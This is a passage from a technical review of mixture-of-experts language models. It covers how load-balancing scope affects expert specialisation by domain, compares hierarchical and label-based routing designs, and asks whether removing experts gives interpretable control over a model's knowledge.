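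Narrow balancing keeps a micro-batch of pure code from overloading the chips that hold the code experts, which helps explain why it became standard. In the 43-billion-parameter model, whole-batch balancing made each training step 5.8% slower. Adding a micro-batch penalty with 1% of the main penalty's weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

### A test with eight scripts

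Nobody knows the ideal routing for ordinary text, so it is hard to measure how far a router falls short of ideal specialisation. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues at Amazon used training text for which they could approximate the ideal routing well. They took equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic, and treated each language as a domain. Their small models had a single MoE layer with 32 experts, four of which processed each token, so each language could have four experts to itself.

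They then built a reference router. A classifier predicted the language of each token from that token alone. If the prediction was correct and its confidence was high enough, the token counted as domain-specific and could go only to its language's four experts. All other tokens, such as digits, punctuation and many names, could go to any expert.

The team varied the share of tokens that had to stay with their language's experts. Restricting about half of the tokens gave the best result, which beat every learned router in the study. Although the eight languages barely share any words, restricting every token gave the worst prediction error, worse than letting the model learn all of its routing. A likely reason is that each language's experts then had to learn separately how to handle digits and punctuation. Strict routing of whole sequences was similarly harmful in the tests by Fan and colleagues.

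To compare learned routers, Falke and colleagues used two measures:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max_d f_i^d}{f_i}, \qquad \text{utilisation} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\Bigl(f_i, \frac{1}{N}\Bigr)$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $f_i^d$ is the part of that share from domain $d$. Purity is therefore the share of an expert's tokens from its main language, averaged over the experts. The team calculated purity only for domain-specific tokens. Utilisation is 1 when the load is perfectly even.

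The following invented example has four experts and two equally common languages.

| Expert | Share of all tokens | Thai | Hindi | Share from main language | Counts towards utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 30% | 0% | 30% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Purity is the average of the fifth column, 0.81, and utilisation is the sum of the last, 0.80. Purity gives expert 4 as much weight as expert 1, although expert 4 handles a quarter as many tokens. The team needed both measures because a model could score well on purity with many nearly idle specialists.

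### Scope matters more than method

Falke and colleagues trained 98 small models with different balancing methods, strengths and scopes. The scope, over which load was balanced, ranged from one sequence, always in a single language, to all 64 sequences in a batch. With one sequence, weakening the penalty raised purity and lowered utilisation almost linearly, so the model could have specialised experts or evenly used ones but not both. Wider scopes gave much better combinations of purity and utilisation. When the scope was wide, the four balancing methods gave similar results, even though one of them enforces a perfectly even load.

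The exception was training systems that strictly limit how many tokens an expert can take from a batch and let the excess tokens skip the experts altogether. In these systems, strong balancing over a narrow scope gave the lowest prediction error because it prevented most of this skipping. A wide scope is therefore of little use if the system can't handle a temporary surge of tokens to the code experts.

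Results also varied with depth. In an eight-layer model, the first MoE layer had low purity under all settings, while the last had higher purity than any of the single-layer models. Wang, Bhagia and Min found a similar difference in domain structure between the early and late layers of both EMO and their standard model.

To check the findings at a larger scale, the team trained models with 9.6 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as before, on two trillion tokens of Dolma3, an ordinary training mix. They balanced the load over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilisation was about 0.96 in all three cases, yet prediction error fell as the scope widened. It fell most on specialised text, such as scientific papers and maths, and less on general web pages. This pattern is consistent with domain experts causing the improvement, but the team didn't measure purity in these models because Dolma3 has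 no reference router, so the results only suggest that specialisation is the reason.

### Do languages stand in for subjects?

Falke and colleagues chose languages because they needed domains that a router could separate token by token, which is easier when the scripts differ. This also makes their test much easier than one that uses subjects as domains. A router that used only the current token could send Thai letters to one set of experts and Hebrew letters to another, and would score high on purity without using context, but it could not separate a comma in a medical article from a comma in a contract.

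English texts on medicine and law have most of their tokens in common, so the ideal fraction of tokens to route strictly by subject is probably well below half. The eight-language results may also not carry over to other data. On the eight-language text, a combined score for purity and utilisation had a rank correlation of −0.80 with prediction error, so models with better scores tended to make better predictions. When Falke and colleagues trained the same 98 configurations on Dolma3, the correlation between their eight-language scores and their error on Dolma3 was only −0.28. The team attributes the weaker correlation to noise in small models and to the uneven mix of domains in Dolma3. Another possible reason is that the settings that suit eight scripts are not the ones that best separate subjects.

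However, the conflict between balancing and specialisation doesn't depend on how the router recognises a domain. If a sequence contains only legal text, requiring even use of experts within that sequence rules out a legal expert, just as it rules out a Thai expert when the text is all Thai. The testbed is therefore good evidence that the scope of balancing affects specialisation, but weak evidence of how much experts specialise by subject when that scope is wide.

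Evidence on subjects comes from less controlled observations. *UltraEP* (2026), a study of how to spread the work over chips, reports that the busiest experts in Qwen3-235B change sharply when the input switches between science, coding and a mixture of domains. The set of busiest experts also drifts from batch to batch within a domain, so part of the change may be unrelated to subject.

### Why balancing can hide a batch's subject

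Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a mathematical explanation for these results. According to their Proposition 2, balancing pushes the router to ignore whatever the hidden states in a batch have in common. If the batch is all code, that could include the features that identify it as code.

They split each token's hidden state into a shared part $\mu$ and an individual part $\xi_t$, and assume the individual parts average to zero. They replace the usual loss with a simpler one, the squared distance between the average routing probabilities and even ones. With $R$ as the router's matrix, the argument runs as follows.

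1. A token's scores are the sum of a shared and an individual part:

$$R h_t = R\mu + R\xi_t$$

2. If the scores are small, the softmax is nearly a straight line. An expert's probability is then about $1/N$, plus $1/N$ times the gap between its score $s_i$ and the average score $\bar s$:

$$p_i \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N}(s_i - \bar s)$$

3. Averaging over the batch cancels the individual parts. Only the shared part can then make the average probabilities uneven, so the loss is about

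$$L \approx \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[(R\mu)_i - \overline{R\mu}\Bigr]^2$$

where $\overline{R\mu}$ is the average of the entries of $R\mu$.

4. This is zero only if $\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score. Adding the same amount to all scores changes neither the probabilities nor the ranking, so $\mu$ no longer affects which experts run.

A small example shows the connection with scope. Suppose the first number in each hidden state is 1 for code and −1 for law, and the second is 1 for punctuation and −1 for words. The router's rows are (0.2, 0.1) for expert 1 and (0, −0.1) for expert 2.

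| Token | Hidden state | Scores | Probability of expert 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation in code | (1, 1) | 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.60 |
| Word in code | (1, −1) | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Punctuation in law | (−1, 1) | −0.1 and −0.1 | 0.50 |
| Word in law | (−1, −1) | −0.3 and 0.1 | 0.40 |

Over all four tokens, expert 1's average probability is 0.50, so the router is balanced even though it favours expert 1 for code. But if code and law arrive in separate batches, the averages are 0.55 and 0.45, and the loss penalises both. Changing the rows to (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) balances both batches. Expert 1 then gets a probability of 0.55 for punctuation and 0.45 for words, whatever the subject. The narrow scope has removed the router's response to subject and left only its response to punctuation.

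Specialisation disappeared under micro-batch balancing in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest this might be because the shared direction changes from one small batch to the next, which keeps the router from finding the informative directions.

The proof depends on strong simplifications. It assumes small scores, which means the router is almost undecided, whereas trained routers often have clear preferences. The simplified loss uses only probabilities and ignores which experts the router selects. The proposition also considers balancing alone, and a router that gave every expert a score of zero for every token would satisfy the balancing objective perfectly. Training to predict the next token works against this, so the router is expected to weaken shared directions rather than remove them.

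Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick examined finished models but didn't train models with different balancing scopes to test the explanation. They acknowledge that a rigorous test of how balancing affects the router would require pre-training experiments. In gpt-oss-20b, which used a balancing loss, the hidden states within a sequence became more alike in deeper layers, and the router largely ignored the direction they shared. The researchers didn't see the router suppress a shared direction in Trinity Mini or Moonlight, which did not rely on a balancing loss. But these two models also used a different optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. In Trinity Mini, the hidden states also didn't become more alike with depth, so the router had less to suppress.

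### Balancing with a bias

Trinity Mini and Moonlight use a method from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. The router adds a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score and selects the experts with the largest totals. After each batch, training updates the bias:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\bar c - c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ received, $\bar c$ is the average over all experts, and $u$ is a small step, typically 0.001. The bias falls by $u$ for an overloaded expert and rises by $u$ for an underloaded one. It affects only which experts run. Their weights in the layer's output still come from the original scores, and no balancing gradient reaches the router, so Proposition 2 doesn't apply.

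Adjusting expert biases in small steps should interfere less with domain experts than a narrow balancing loss does. One code-heavy batch lowers the code expert's bias by only 0.001, and a later batch with little code raises it again. In models with three billion parameters, the method lowered perplexity from 7.97 to 7.92, and the busiest expert's load on the validation text fell from 52% above average to 4% above.

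However, part of the advantage came from the scope over which tokens are counted. DeepSeek's bias method counts them over the whole batch, while many models with a balancing loss used a much narrower scope. Qiu and colleagues tested both methods at two scopes and measured perplexity in their smallest model.

| Method | 4 sequences | 512 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss | 8.167 | 8.038 |
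| Bias | 8.521 | 8.080 |

The bias and the balancing loss performed similarly at the wide scope, but the bias did considerably worse at the narrow scope. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* found the same prediction error with the bias as with a loss over the whole batch, and Falke's team found little difference on their eight languages. Domain experts therefore do not depend on avoiding the balancing loss.

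Reports conflict on whether the bias is enough by itself. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) credits DeepSeek with finding that models with only the bias do worse than models that also have a balancing loss. But when DeepSeek replaced the balancing losses with the bias in a 229-billion-parameter model, most scores improved, for example from 70.7% to 74.5% on GSM8K, although MMLU fell from 68.3% to 67.2%. According to Tao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 combines the bias with a very weak loss within each sequence. That loss discourages domain experts, but its low weight should limit the effect.

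Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, keep a running average of the router's probabilities over past batches and penalise unevenness in that average. They argue that any estimate from a small batch pushes the router to balance that batch, when the aim is balance over all the training text.

### A low loss does not prove an even load

Comparisons of specialisation at "equal balance" need a reliable measure of balance, and the value of the standard loss isn't one. Tao and colleagues show this with two experts and six tokens. The router gives expert 1 a probability of 1.0 for two tokens and 0.4 for the other four, so expert 2 wins those four by a narrow margin. The experts' shares are 1/3 and 2/3, while their average probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The loss is

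$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.6 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.4\right) \approx 0.93$$

which is lower than the value of 1 for perfectly even use. They call this "token gerrymandering", after the practice of winning many districts by small margins. Widening the scope doesn't prevent it, because the same mismatch between shares and probabilities can occur over any amount of text.

Something similar happened in a real training run with 64 experts per layer and a balancing loss computed within each sequence. With a weight of 0.05, the balancing loss summed over 47 layers fell from 46.9 to 41.3, but the heaviest expert load rose from 2.7 to 6.3 times the average and next-token prediction got worse. A copy continued from the same point with a weight of 0.005 kept its load stable and improved its predictions. Tao and colleagues did not record the data needed to confirm that gerrymandering was the cause.

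*Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases* (2026) steers categories of data towards particular experts and reports that this changes the balancing loss by only 0.06–0.22%. This is consistent with domain structure and balance being compatible, but the experts' actual loads would be better evidence. The paper also found that strong balancing suppresses the effect of this steering.

Two-level models can also balance load across whole groups of experts. If the load must be even across groups within each document, no group can be reserved for medicine. Molodtsov and colleagues build on designs that use a fixed number of experts from every group, which in effect balances the groups over a single token, the narrowest possible scope.

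## Whether the two-level router or the document signal produces the domains

EMO chooses a pool of experts once per document, then chooses individual experts from that pool. Its domain groups could come from the two-level routing, from choosing the pool per document, or from both. Most other two-level models don't use a document signal, so they should show what a hierarchy does without one. The evidence favours the document signal, but nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle the question.

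### What a second level adds

A two-level router splits the probability of expert $e$ into two factors, where $x$ is the token's hidden state and $g$ is the group that contains the expert:

$$p(e \mid x) = p(g \mid x)\; p(e \mid x, g)$$

The toy router from the first section gave its four experts probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If experts 1 and 3 form group A, the group's probability is 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73. Expert 1's probability within the group is 0.64 / 0.73 = 0.88, and multiplying 0.73 by 0.88 gives its original probability of 0.64.

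That router was flat, so the formula holds for any router and any grouping, even one that pairs a medical expert with a punctuation expert. A hierarchy matters only if the model learns the group factor separately or drops whole groups. Even then, neither factor contains the information that "asthma" and the comma after it come from the same article, so the router could just as well learn one group for nouns and another for punctuation.

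EMO has neither fixed groups nor a separate group router, so its domain groups can't depend on having a built-in hierarchy of experts.

Molodtsov and colleagues trace hierarchical mixtures to a 1994 paper by Jordan and Jacobs. The usual argument for them, given in *On Expert Estimation in Hierarchical Mixture of Experts* (2024), is that several layers of routers divide the inputs recursively, so experts can specialise in smaller regions. A single router choosing among many experts may cause interference between them. This argument supports expecting some specialisation, but not necessarily by domain, because a region of hidden states can correspond to a word class as easily as to a subject.

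Shazeer and colleagues brought two-level routing to large language models in 2017 to reduce the number of options at each routing step when there are thousands of experts. The first router picked groups of experts, and each group had its own second router and sat on one device. They trained flat models with up to 256 experts and two-level models with 256 to 4,096, all with four active experts per token. The largest model had 24% lower perplexity than the smallest, but it also had about a thousand times as many experts.

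Their models were trained on single sentences from news articles in shuffled order, so they had a two-level router but no document signal. This is close to the experiment needed to tell the two explanations apart. But the team described the specialisations of individual experts, not of groups, and news text alone would be a poor test of specialisation by domain.

### Groups that follow the hardware

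Hi-MoE, the design by Molodtsov and colleagues, sorts the experts into four fixed groups and runs the same number from each group on every token. It adds two terms to the training loss:

$$R_{\text{inter}} = \lambda_{\text{inter}} \sum_{i \in K} p_i^2, \qquad R_{\text{intra}} = -\lambda_{\text{intra}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^2$$

As before, $K$ is the set of selected experts and $N$ is the number of experts in the layer. $R_{\text{inter}}$ penalises the router for concentrating its weight on a few of the selected experts, which helps spread the work over the groups. $R_{\text{intra}}$ rewards the router for concentrating its weight on a few experts instead of spreading it over all of them.

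The two terms partly cancel. In most experiments, $\lambda_{\text{inter}}$ was 0.05 and $\lambda_{\text{intra}}$ was 0.1. If experts 1 and 2 run in the toy layer, the terms are about 0.023 and −0.048. Together they still reward concentration, but half as strongly for the selected experts as $R_{\text{intra}}$ alone would. Neither term depends on what the text is about or which document it comes from.

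The team compared several versions of a model with about one billion parameters, trained on 49 billion tokens of web text. The paper labels the middle column perplexity, but its values, near 3, look more like the average prediction error. The last column is the standard deviation of the experts' loads divided by the mean load.

| Model | Prediction error | Variation in load |
|---|---|---|
| Flat routing | 2.985 | 0.31 |
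| Fixed groups | 2.977 | 0.25 |
| Fixed groups with $R_{\text{inter}}$ | 2.972 | 0.21 |
| Fixed groups with $R_{\text{intra}}$ | 2.960 | 0.27 |
| Hi-MoE (both terms and a correction for overused experts) | 2.947 | 0.23 |

Grouping by itself lowered the error by 0.008, well within the variation between training runs (about 0.025). Most of the improvement came from $R_{\text{intra}}$, whose formula doesn't involve groups and would work just as well in a flat model. The published tests don't include a flat model with that term, so they can't show that the gain depends on a hierarchy.

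In the same experiment, the groups seemed to have little effect on which experts the flat model's router selected. The four experts selected for a token came from 3.142 of the four groups on average, and choosing four of the eight experts at random would give 3.143. The groups reflected where experts were stored, and nothing in the flat model encouraged the router to select experts that were stored together.

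Molodtsov and colleagues then trained a larger Hi-MoE model with OLMoE's architecture on 58.5 billion tokens. Compared with OLMoE trained on the same text, it had lower perplexity on 10 of 11 validation sets, with reductions from 1.2% on code to 7.6% on books. These results measure how well the model predicts text from different domains, but they don't show which experts process it. The paper also reports a 22% relative improvement on MMLU's science and technology questions, but accuracy rose from 21.2% to 25.9%, and guessing would score 25%.

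### Groups of similar experts

*Breaking the MoE LLM Trilemma* comes closer to a fair test than Hi-MoE, because each token there normally uses only one group. That design starts with the experts and regroups them during training, every 100 steps in models with up to 256 experts. The similarity of experts $i$ and $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = \alpha \cos(W_i, W_j) + (1-\alpha)\cos(\mu_i, \mu_j)$$

Here $W_i$ contains the expert's weights, $\mu_i$ is a running average of the tokens it has received, and $\alpha$ is 0.7. A clustering algorithm puts similar experts into groups of equal size.

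Two experts could end up in the same group because both receive medical terms or because both receive commas. The method also limits how much the experts in a group can differ, since they share one large weight matrix and each adds only a small correction. This saves memory, but it leaves little room for a medical group to divide into, say, an anatomy expert and a pharmacology expert.

The paper includes a test without the two-stage routing. Its small models had 32 experts in eight groups, and the scores are averages across GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

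| Version | GLUE score | Thousand tokens per second | Variation in load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.5 | 10.2 | 0.12 |
| Without two-stage routing | 83.4 | 9.1 | 0.28 |
| Groups fixed during training | 82.0 | 9.0 | 0.22 |

Two-stage routing made the model faster and balanced its load more evenly, but changed the GLUE score by less than the variation between runs (0.2). Updating the groups had a larger effect. These results don't show what the groups specialised in, because a model could divide work among its experts differently and still get the same score.

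The ablation is weak evidence even about quality, because some of the paper's other results are hard to believe. The paper reports 62.5% on MMLU for a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens, while EMO scored 42.8% after training on more than a trillion.

### Three ways to divide the same tokens

A method can make experts more specialised without making them specialise by domain. The easiest way to see this is with mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, prove that the total variety in routing is the sum of a part between domains and a part within them. The part within domains can be split again by document:

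$$I(\text{expert}; \text{token}) = I(\text{expert}; \text{domain}) + I(\text{expert}; \text{document} \mid \text{domain}) + I(\text{expert}; \text{token} \mid \text{document})$$

Suppose a router divides the tokens of four equally long documents between two experts. Two of the documents are about code and two are about law, and half of each document's tokens are punctuation. The router can split the tokens evenly in at least three ways.

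| Expert 1 receives | Between domains | Between documents in a domain | Within documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both code documents | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| One code and one law document | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| All punctuation | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

The total is one bit in every row. Both experts are used equally over the four documents, so load balancing over the whole batch can't favour the first row over the others. $R_{\text{intra}}$ can't either, because the router is completely decisive in all three rows. Molodtsov and colleagues prove that, if experts are used evenly, more decisive routing raises a related measure of information between experts and tokens. They treat this as specialisation, but a router that sorts purely by word can score as highly on this measure as one that sorts by subject.

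Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, tried to get useful groups of experts from unlabelled text by maximising the total directly. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{MI}} = -H(\text{expert}) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(\text{expert} \mid x_t)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. The first term asks for even use of the experts over the batch, and the second for a confident choice on each token. In the example, the loss is −1 for every row.

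Shen and colleagues adapted the idea from *Mod-Squad* (2022), which maximises the mutual information between experts and labelled tasks. If the tasks were code and law, that loss would reward only the first row. Replacing tasks with tokens removed the need for labels, but also removed what distinguished the first row from the third.

ModuleFormer can still be reduced to a subset of experts for a particular task, but this requires fine-tuning on the task with an added loss that pushes the router to use fewer experts. Engineers then delete the rarely used ones, so the task's training data helps to create the subset. Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce ModuleFormer and found it no better than a standard mixture-of-experts model. Its performance fell sharply with less than 40% of the experts, whereas EMO lost little when it kept only an eighth of them. They published no scores for the reproduction,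 so it is hard to judge how fair the comparison was. The result does fit the mathematics, though, since a loss that doesn't depend on subject shouldn't be expected to produce subject experts.

EMO's document pools limit the variety in the last column of the table. If a pool is small, the router can't send tokens from one document to many experts, and balancing over the whole batch then moves the variety into the other two columns. In the strictest case, the pools rule out the third row, but they still allow the second, in which each expert takes one code document and one law document.

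Two medical articles must therefore reach the same pool for some other reason, most likely because their hidden states are similar. If so, the document constraint makes the model choose experts for whole texts, and the similarity of hidden states leads it to choose them by subject.

### Groups made from labels

Subject labels directly reward what the first row describes, and they don't require a two-level router. *Train separately, merge together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) compares two label-based methods, BTX (Branch-Train-MiX) and FlexOlmo. BTX trains a complete dense model for each domain, while FlexOlmo copies a shared base model, trains only a new feed-forward expert on each domain, and merges the experts afterwards.

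BAR extends FlexOlmo to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. It has experts for maths, code, tool use and safety, plus a frozen expert from the base model. BAR trains its router last, on 5% of the instruction data. It averaged 49.1 across 19 benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for BTX and 50.5 for a single model retrained on everything.

BAR also provides direct evidence of separate domain experts. Replacing its code expert with a better one raised the combined model's code score by 16.5 points and left its scores in other domains almost unchanged. In standard models, experts that matter for code often matter for other subjects too. But BAR has a code expert only because people chose in advance to include one.

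Some of what a domain requires evidently lies outside its expert. Training on only one domain's instruction data badly damaged general abilities, so the team mixed in general data. When they tried reinforcement learning with all the shared layers frozen, the model learned nothing.

Expert Divergence Learning uses labels more gently. All experts train together on all the data, and an extra loss pushes the domains' routing apart. For each labelled domain, Li and colleagues average the router's probabilities over its sequences in the batch. They then compare every pair of domains with the divergence $D$ that Bandarkar and colleagues used for translations:

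$$L_{\text{ED}} = \text{average over pairs } (j,k) \text{ of } -\log\bigl(D(\bar p_j, \bar p_k) + \epsilon\bigr)$$

Here $\bar p_j$ is the average for domain $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The logarithm makes the push strongest for domains with nearly identical routing.

The simpler version labels each sequence by its source, as English web text, Chinese web text or maths. The abstract's description of the labels as inherent in the training data fits only this version. The other version has 49 labels: 24 topics that classifiers assigned to the English text, 24 that they assigned to the Chinese text, and one label for maths. The topics follow the method behind WebOrganizer, the collection used to compare domains in EMO.

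The team trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens and averaged their scores on seven benchmarks.

| Total parameters | No labels | 3 labels | 49 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 34.13 | 33.98 | 34.91 |
| 8 billion | 35.10 | 35.54 | 35.77 |
| 15 billion | 35.59 | 36.34 | 36.65 |

The 49 labels helped at every model size, but only by about a point or less, and MMLU scores did not improve in the two larger models.

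To test specialisation, the team shuffled the rows of the router in one layer at a time, which sends tokens to the wrong experts. This would do little harm if the experts were interchangeable. In most layers it raised perplexity more in the models trained with labels, especially in the fifth layer with 49 labels. This shows that the experts had become harder to swap, but not that they had specialised by domain, since experts that specialise in punctuation are also hard to swap. Heat maps showed less overlap between domains, but the three test sets were English, Chinese and maths, so language explains much of the contrast. Nobody checked whether English law and English medicine used different experts.

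### When learned groups beat true labels

Labels might even be a handicap. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis, 2025) compares learned routing with routing by the correct label, using 350,000 sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. The model compresses each drawing into 32 numbers. A router uses these numbers to choose one expert, which reconstructs the drawing.

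With about seven active experts, learned routing had a reconstruction error of 15.7, compared with 16.6 for routing by label. The experts partly matched the categories, with a correlation of 0.80, but some differences were sensible. For example, cats that looked like human faces went to the face expert, and with 23 experts, horizontal and vertical pencils went to different experts.

The comparison favours learned routing, because it could use seven experts while routing by label had to use five. The study covers only five categories, and about half of the experts stayed inactive. Nikolic and colleagues report that a simple classifier using the 32 numbers predicted the chosen expert more accurately than it predicted the true category (93.4% against 85.1%). That result is nearly guaranteed, since the router chose the expert from the same numbers.

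The study applies only partly to text. Its router chooses once for a complete drawing, which is much more like choosing experts for a document than for a token. A sketch has no equivalent of "the", which occurs in every subject and could have an expert of its own. The result therefore supports the idea that groups of whole items can form without labels and may suit the model better than human categories, but it provides little evidence about whether a router that handles tokens separately would group them by subject.

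It agrees with one finding on text. In the eight-language testbed by Falke and colleagues, learned routing also beat routing every token strictly by label.

### What the comparison isolates

The designs differ most in what determines the group and over how much text.

| Design | What determines the group | Unit | Main purpose | Evidence of specialisation in domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer and colleagues' two-level model | First router | Token | Handling thousands of experts | None for groups |
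| Hi-MoE | Nothing, as all groups run | Token | Even load across chips | None for text |
| Dynamic clustering | Closest prototype | Token | Speed and memory | None |
| ModuleFormer | No groups | Token | Removable experts | Task subsets after fine-tuning |
| EMO | Average routing in the document | Document | Usable subsets | Subset tests and routing on 24 web domains |
| Expert Divergence Learning | No groups, but labels separate the routing | Labelled sequence | Less redundant experts | Routing on two languages and maths |
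| BAR | People who sort the data | Labelled dataset | Separate upgrades | Effects of replacing one expert |
| Sketch model | Learned router | Whole drawing | Studying experts | Match with five image categories |

The designs with clear evidence of domain experts in text use labels or documents. But none of the two-level token routers was tested for domains in text, so their empty cells in this table don't show that they lack domain groups. These routers also differ from EMO in size, data and purpose, so comparing rows can't establish a cause.

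The strongest evidence is still the comparison between EMO and its standard model, which share an architecture and training data. It shows that the document-pool constraint causes the difference in their domain subsets, and that this difference doesn't need a separate group router, since neither model has one. But the constraint both limits the model to fewer experts and makes tokens from the same document share them. EMO may do well with 32 experts partly because its training often restricted it to small pools, while the standard model's training did not. This can't be the whole explanation, because performance with randomly chosen subsets soon fell to chance.

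Having each pool cover tokens from many unrelated documents in the batch would separate these effects. The text should stay intact so that attention still has normal context, and the pools would be the same size as in EMO. If the model still had good medical and legal subsets, limiting the number of experts would be enough to produce them, whereas if the subsets collapsed, the document signal would be essential.

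Another version could build each pool from several documents with the same subject label. A large improvement over EMO would suggest that documents are a poor substitute for labels. It would also show how much of EMO's routing reflects differences between documents on the same subject (the second row in the code and law example).

The other missing experiment is two-level token routing without document pools. A model could have 128 experts in four groups of 32, with each token choosing one group and then eight experts within it. Everything else, including balancing over the whole batch, should match the standard model. Researchers could then remove all but one group and test the model on law or medicine, and check whether the groups correspond to subjects or to prepositions and names. Letting each document choose one of the same four groups would show whether fixed groups add anything once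 the document signal is present.

Wang, Bhagia and Min tested pool sizes, shared experts and balancing, but not these alternatives, and no one else seems to have published such tests. They needn't take much compute. The gap between EMO and the standard model was already clear after 130 billion tokens, and the larger Hi-MoE model took only about 632 GPU-hours to train. Testing shuffled pools could take even less compute if they were added to the released standard model for a final 50 billion tokens of training, as the team did with real documents.

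## Whether domain patterns make a model interpretable

Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that EMO's domain groups could help developers monitor the model or switch off risky knowledge. Both uses would require much more than a match between experts and subjects. Someone who calls a model interpretable because of its routing could be making any of four claims, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one above it.

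| Claim | Meaning for a "medical expert" | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The router selects it more often for medical text | Selection counts on labelled text, with a baseline |
| Prediction | A reader of its description can tell which new passages it will process | Correct predictions on new text, including near misses |
| Control | Disabling it harms medical answers and leaves other answers alone | Interventions tested on several domains, with controls |
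| Monitoring | Its activity reliably shows when the model is using medical knowledge | Rates of misses and false alarms, including on misleading inputs |

### From correlation to prediction

Many studies have found correlations. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) condenses them into a fingerprint for each prompt. If expert $e$ in layer $\ell$ runs $A_{\ell,e}$ times on the prompt, its entry in the fingerprint is

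$$s_{\ell,e} = \frac{A_{\ell,e}}{\sum_{j} A_{\ell,j}}$$

A model with 16 layers of 64 experts gives 1,024 such numbers. These could be enough to tell code from poetry even if nobody knows what any one expert does.

Descriptions of experts only partly predict when those experts activate. The descriptions by Lasy and colleagues had modest scores, although the language model that wrote them was also given passages in which the same token had not activated the expert, which should have helped it describe the context and not just the word. The labels by Herbst and colleagues did well mainly on the passages where an expert was most active.

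Correlation and prediction don't show what happens when somebody changes an expert. Engmann and colleagues describe this gap using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates what we can learn by observing a system from what we can learn by intervening in it. The statistics they tested didn't reliably predict which of a token's active experts mattered more. The router's weight on the token itself did in OLMoE's last layer, with an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Their test could therefore detect an effect of that size, which makes the failure of the other statistics more informative.

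Dong and colleagues came closer to controlling a model through its experts. When they removed a domain's own experts from DeepSeek-R1, performance fell mostly in that domain. Other researchers have tried to design models that make this kind of control easier.

### Removing knowledge from Monet

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, tried to get monosemantic experts by making them very numerous. Each layer has 262,144 experts. Separate weights for all of them would take too much memory, so one version of Monet stores 512 input halves and 512 output halves, and combines every input half with every output half:

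$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

Here $U_i$ and $b_i$ belong to input half $i$, $V_j$ and $c_j$ belong to output half $j$, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. The router scores the two halves independently, so this isn't two-level routing, where the choice of a group limits the choice of experts. Each expert shares its input half with 511 others, so the experts aren't fully separate.

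Park and colleagues divided MMLU into 14 domains. They counted an expert as a specialist if its routing probability for one domain was at least twice that for any other, and nearly a third of the experts qualified. They then removed one domain's specialists at a time and tested all 14 domains. No expert in OLMoE met this criterion, so they instead removed its most active expert for each domain. The averages below, in percentage points, come from their published grids.

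| Model | Change in the targeted domain | Change in the other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| OLMoE | −4.9 | −2.2 |

The damage in Monet was much more selective. History had by far the most specialists, yet removing them changed no other domain's score by more than 1.2 points, so the number of experts removed doesn't fully explain the losses. OLMoE also lost more in the targeted domain than elsewhere, which suggests some domain structure even though none of its experts met the strict criterion. But the rules for removing experts differed between the two models, so the differences in the table can't be attributed to design alone.

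Monet's losses are also small in absolute terms. Models of this size (1.4 billion parameters) scored only 34–35% on MMLU, about ten points above guessing. A loss of 2.7 points is between a quarter and a third of that margin, so the model apparently kept much of what it knew about a subject. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points in law. It fell by 4.1 points in engineering, but that is only six of 145 questions.

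Removing specialists worked better for programming languages. In a Monet model trained on code, removing the Python specialists lowered the Python score by 30.6 points, and removing the JavaScript specialists lowered the JavaScript score by 9.1. The other languages lost 0.6 to 1.8 points on average. This is good evidence of control, but programming languages have distinctive keywords and punctuation, which may make them easy to separate for the same reason Arabic was in Command A+.

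Monet's design reduces general performance only slightly. The better of its two versions at this size averaged 47.8% on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.4% for a similar dense model. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, take another approach: few neurons are active within each expert, and the router favours the experts with the sparsest activity. They report that, in tests on chess and language, this gives better interpretability than sparse autoencoders. Their language model also predicts text better than GPT-2, though GPT-2 is a weak baseline by 2026.

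### Changing a single expert

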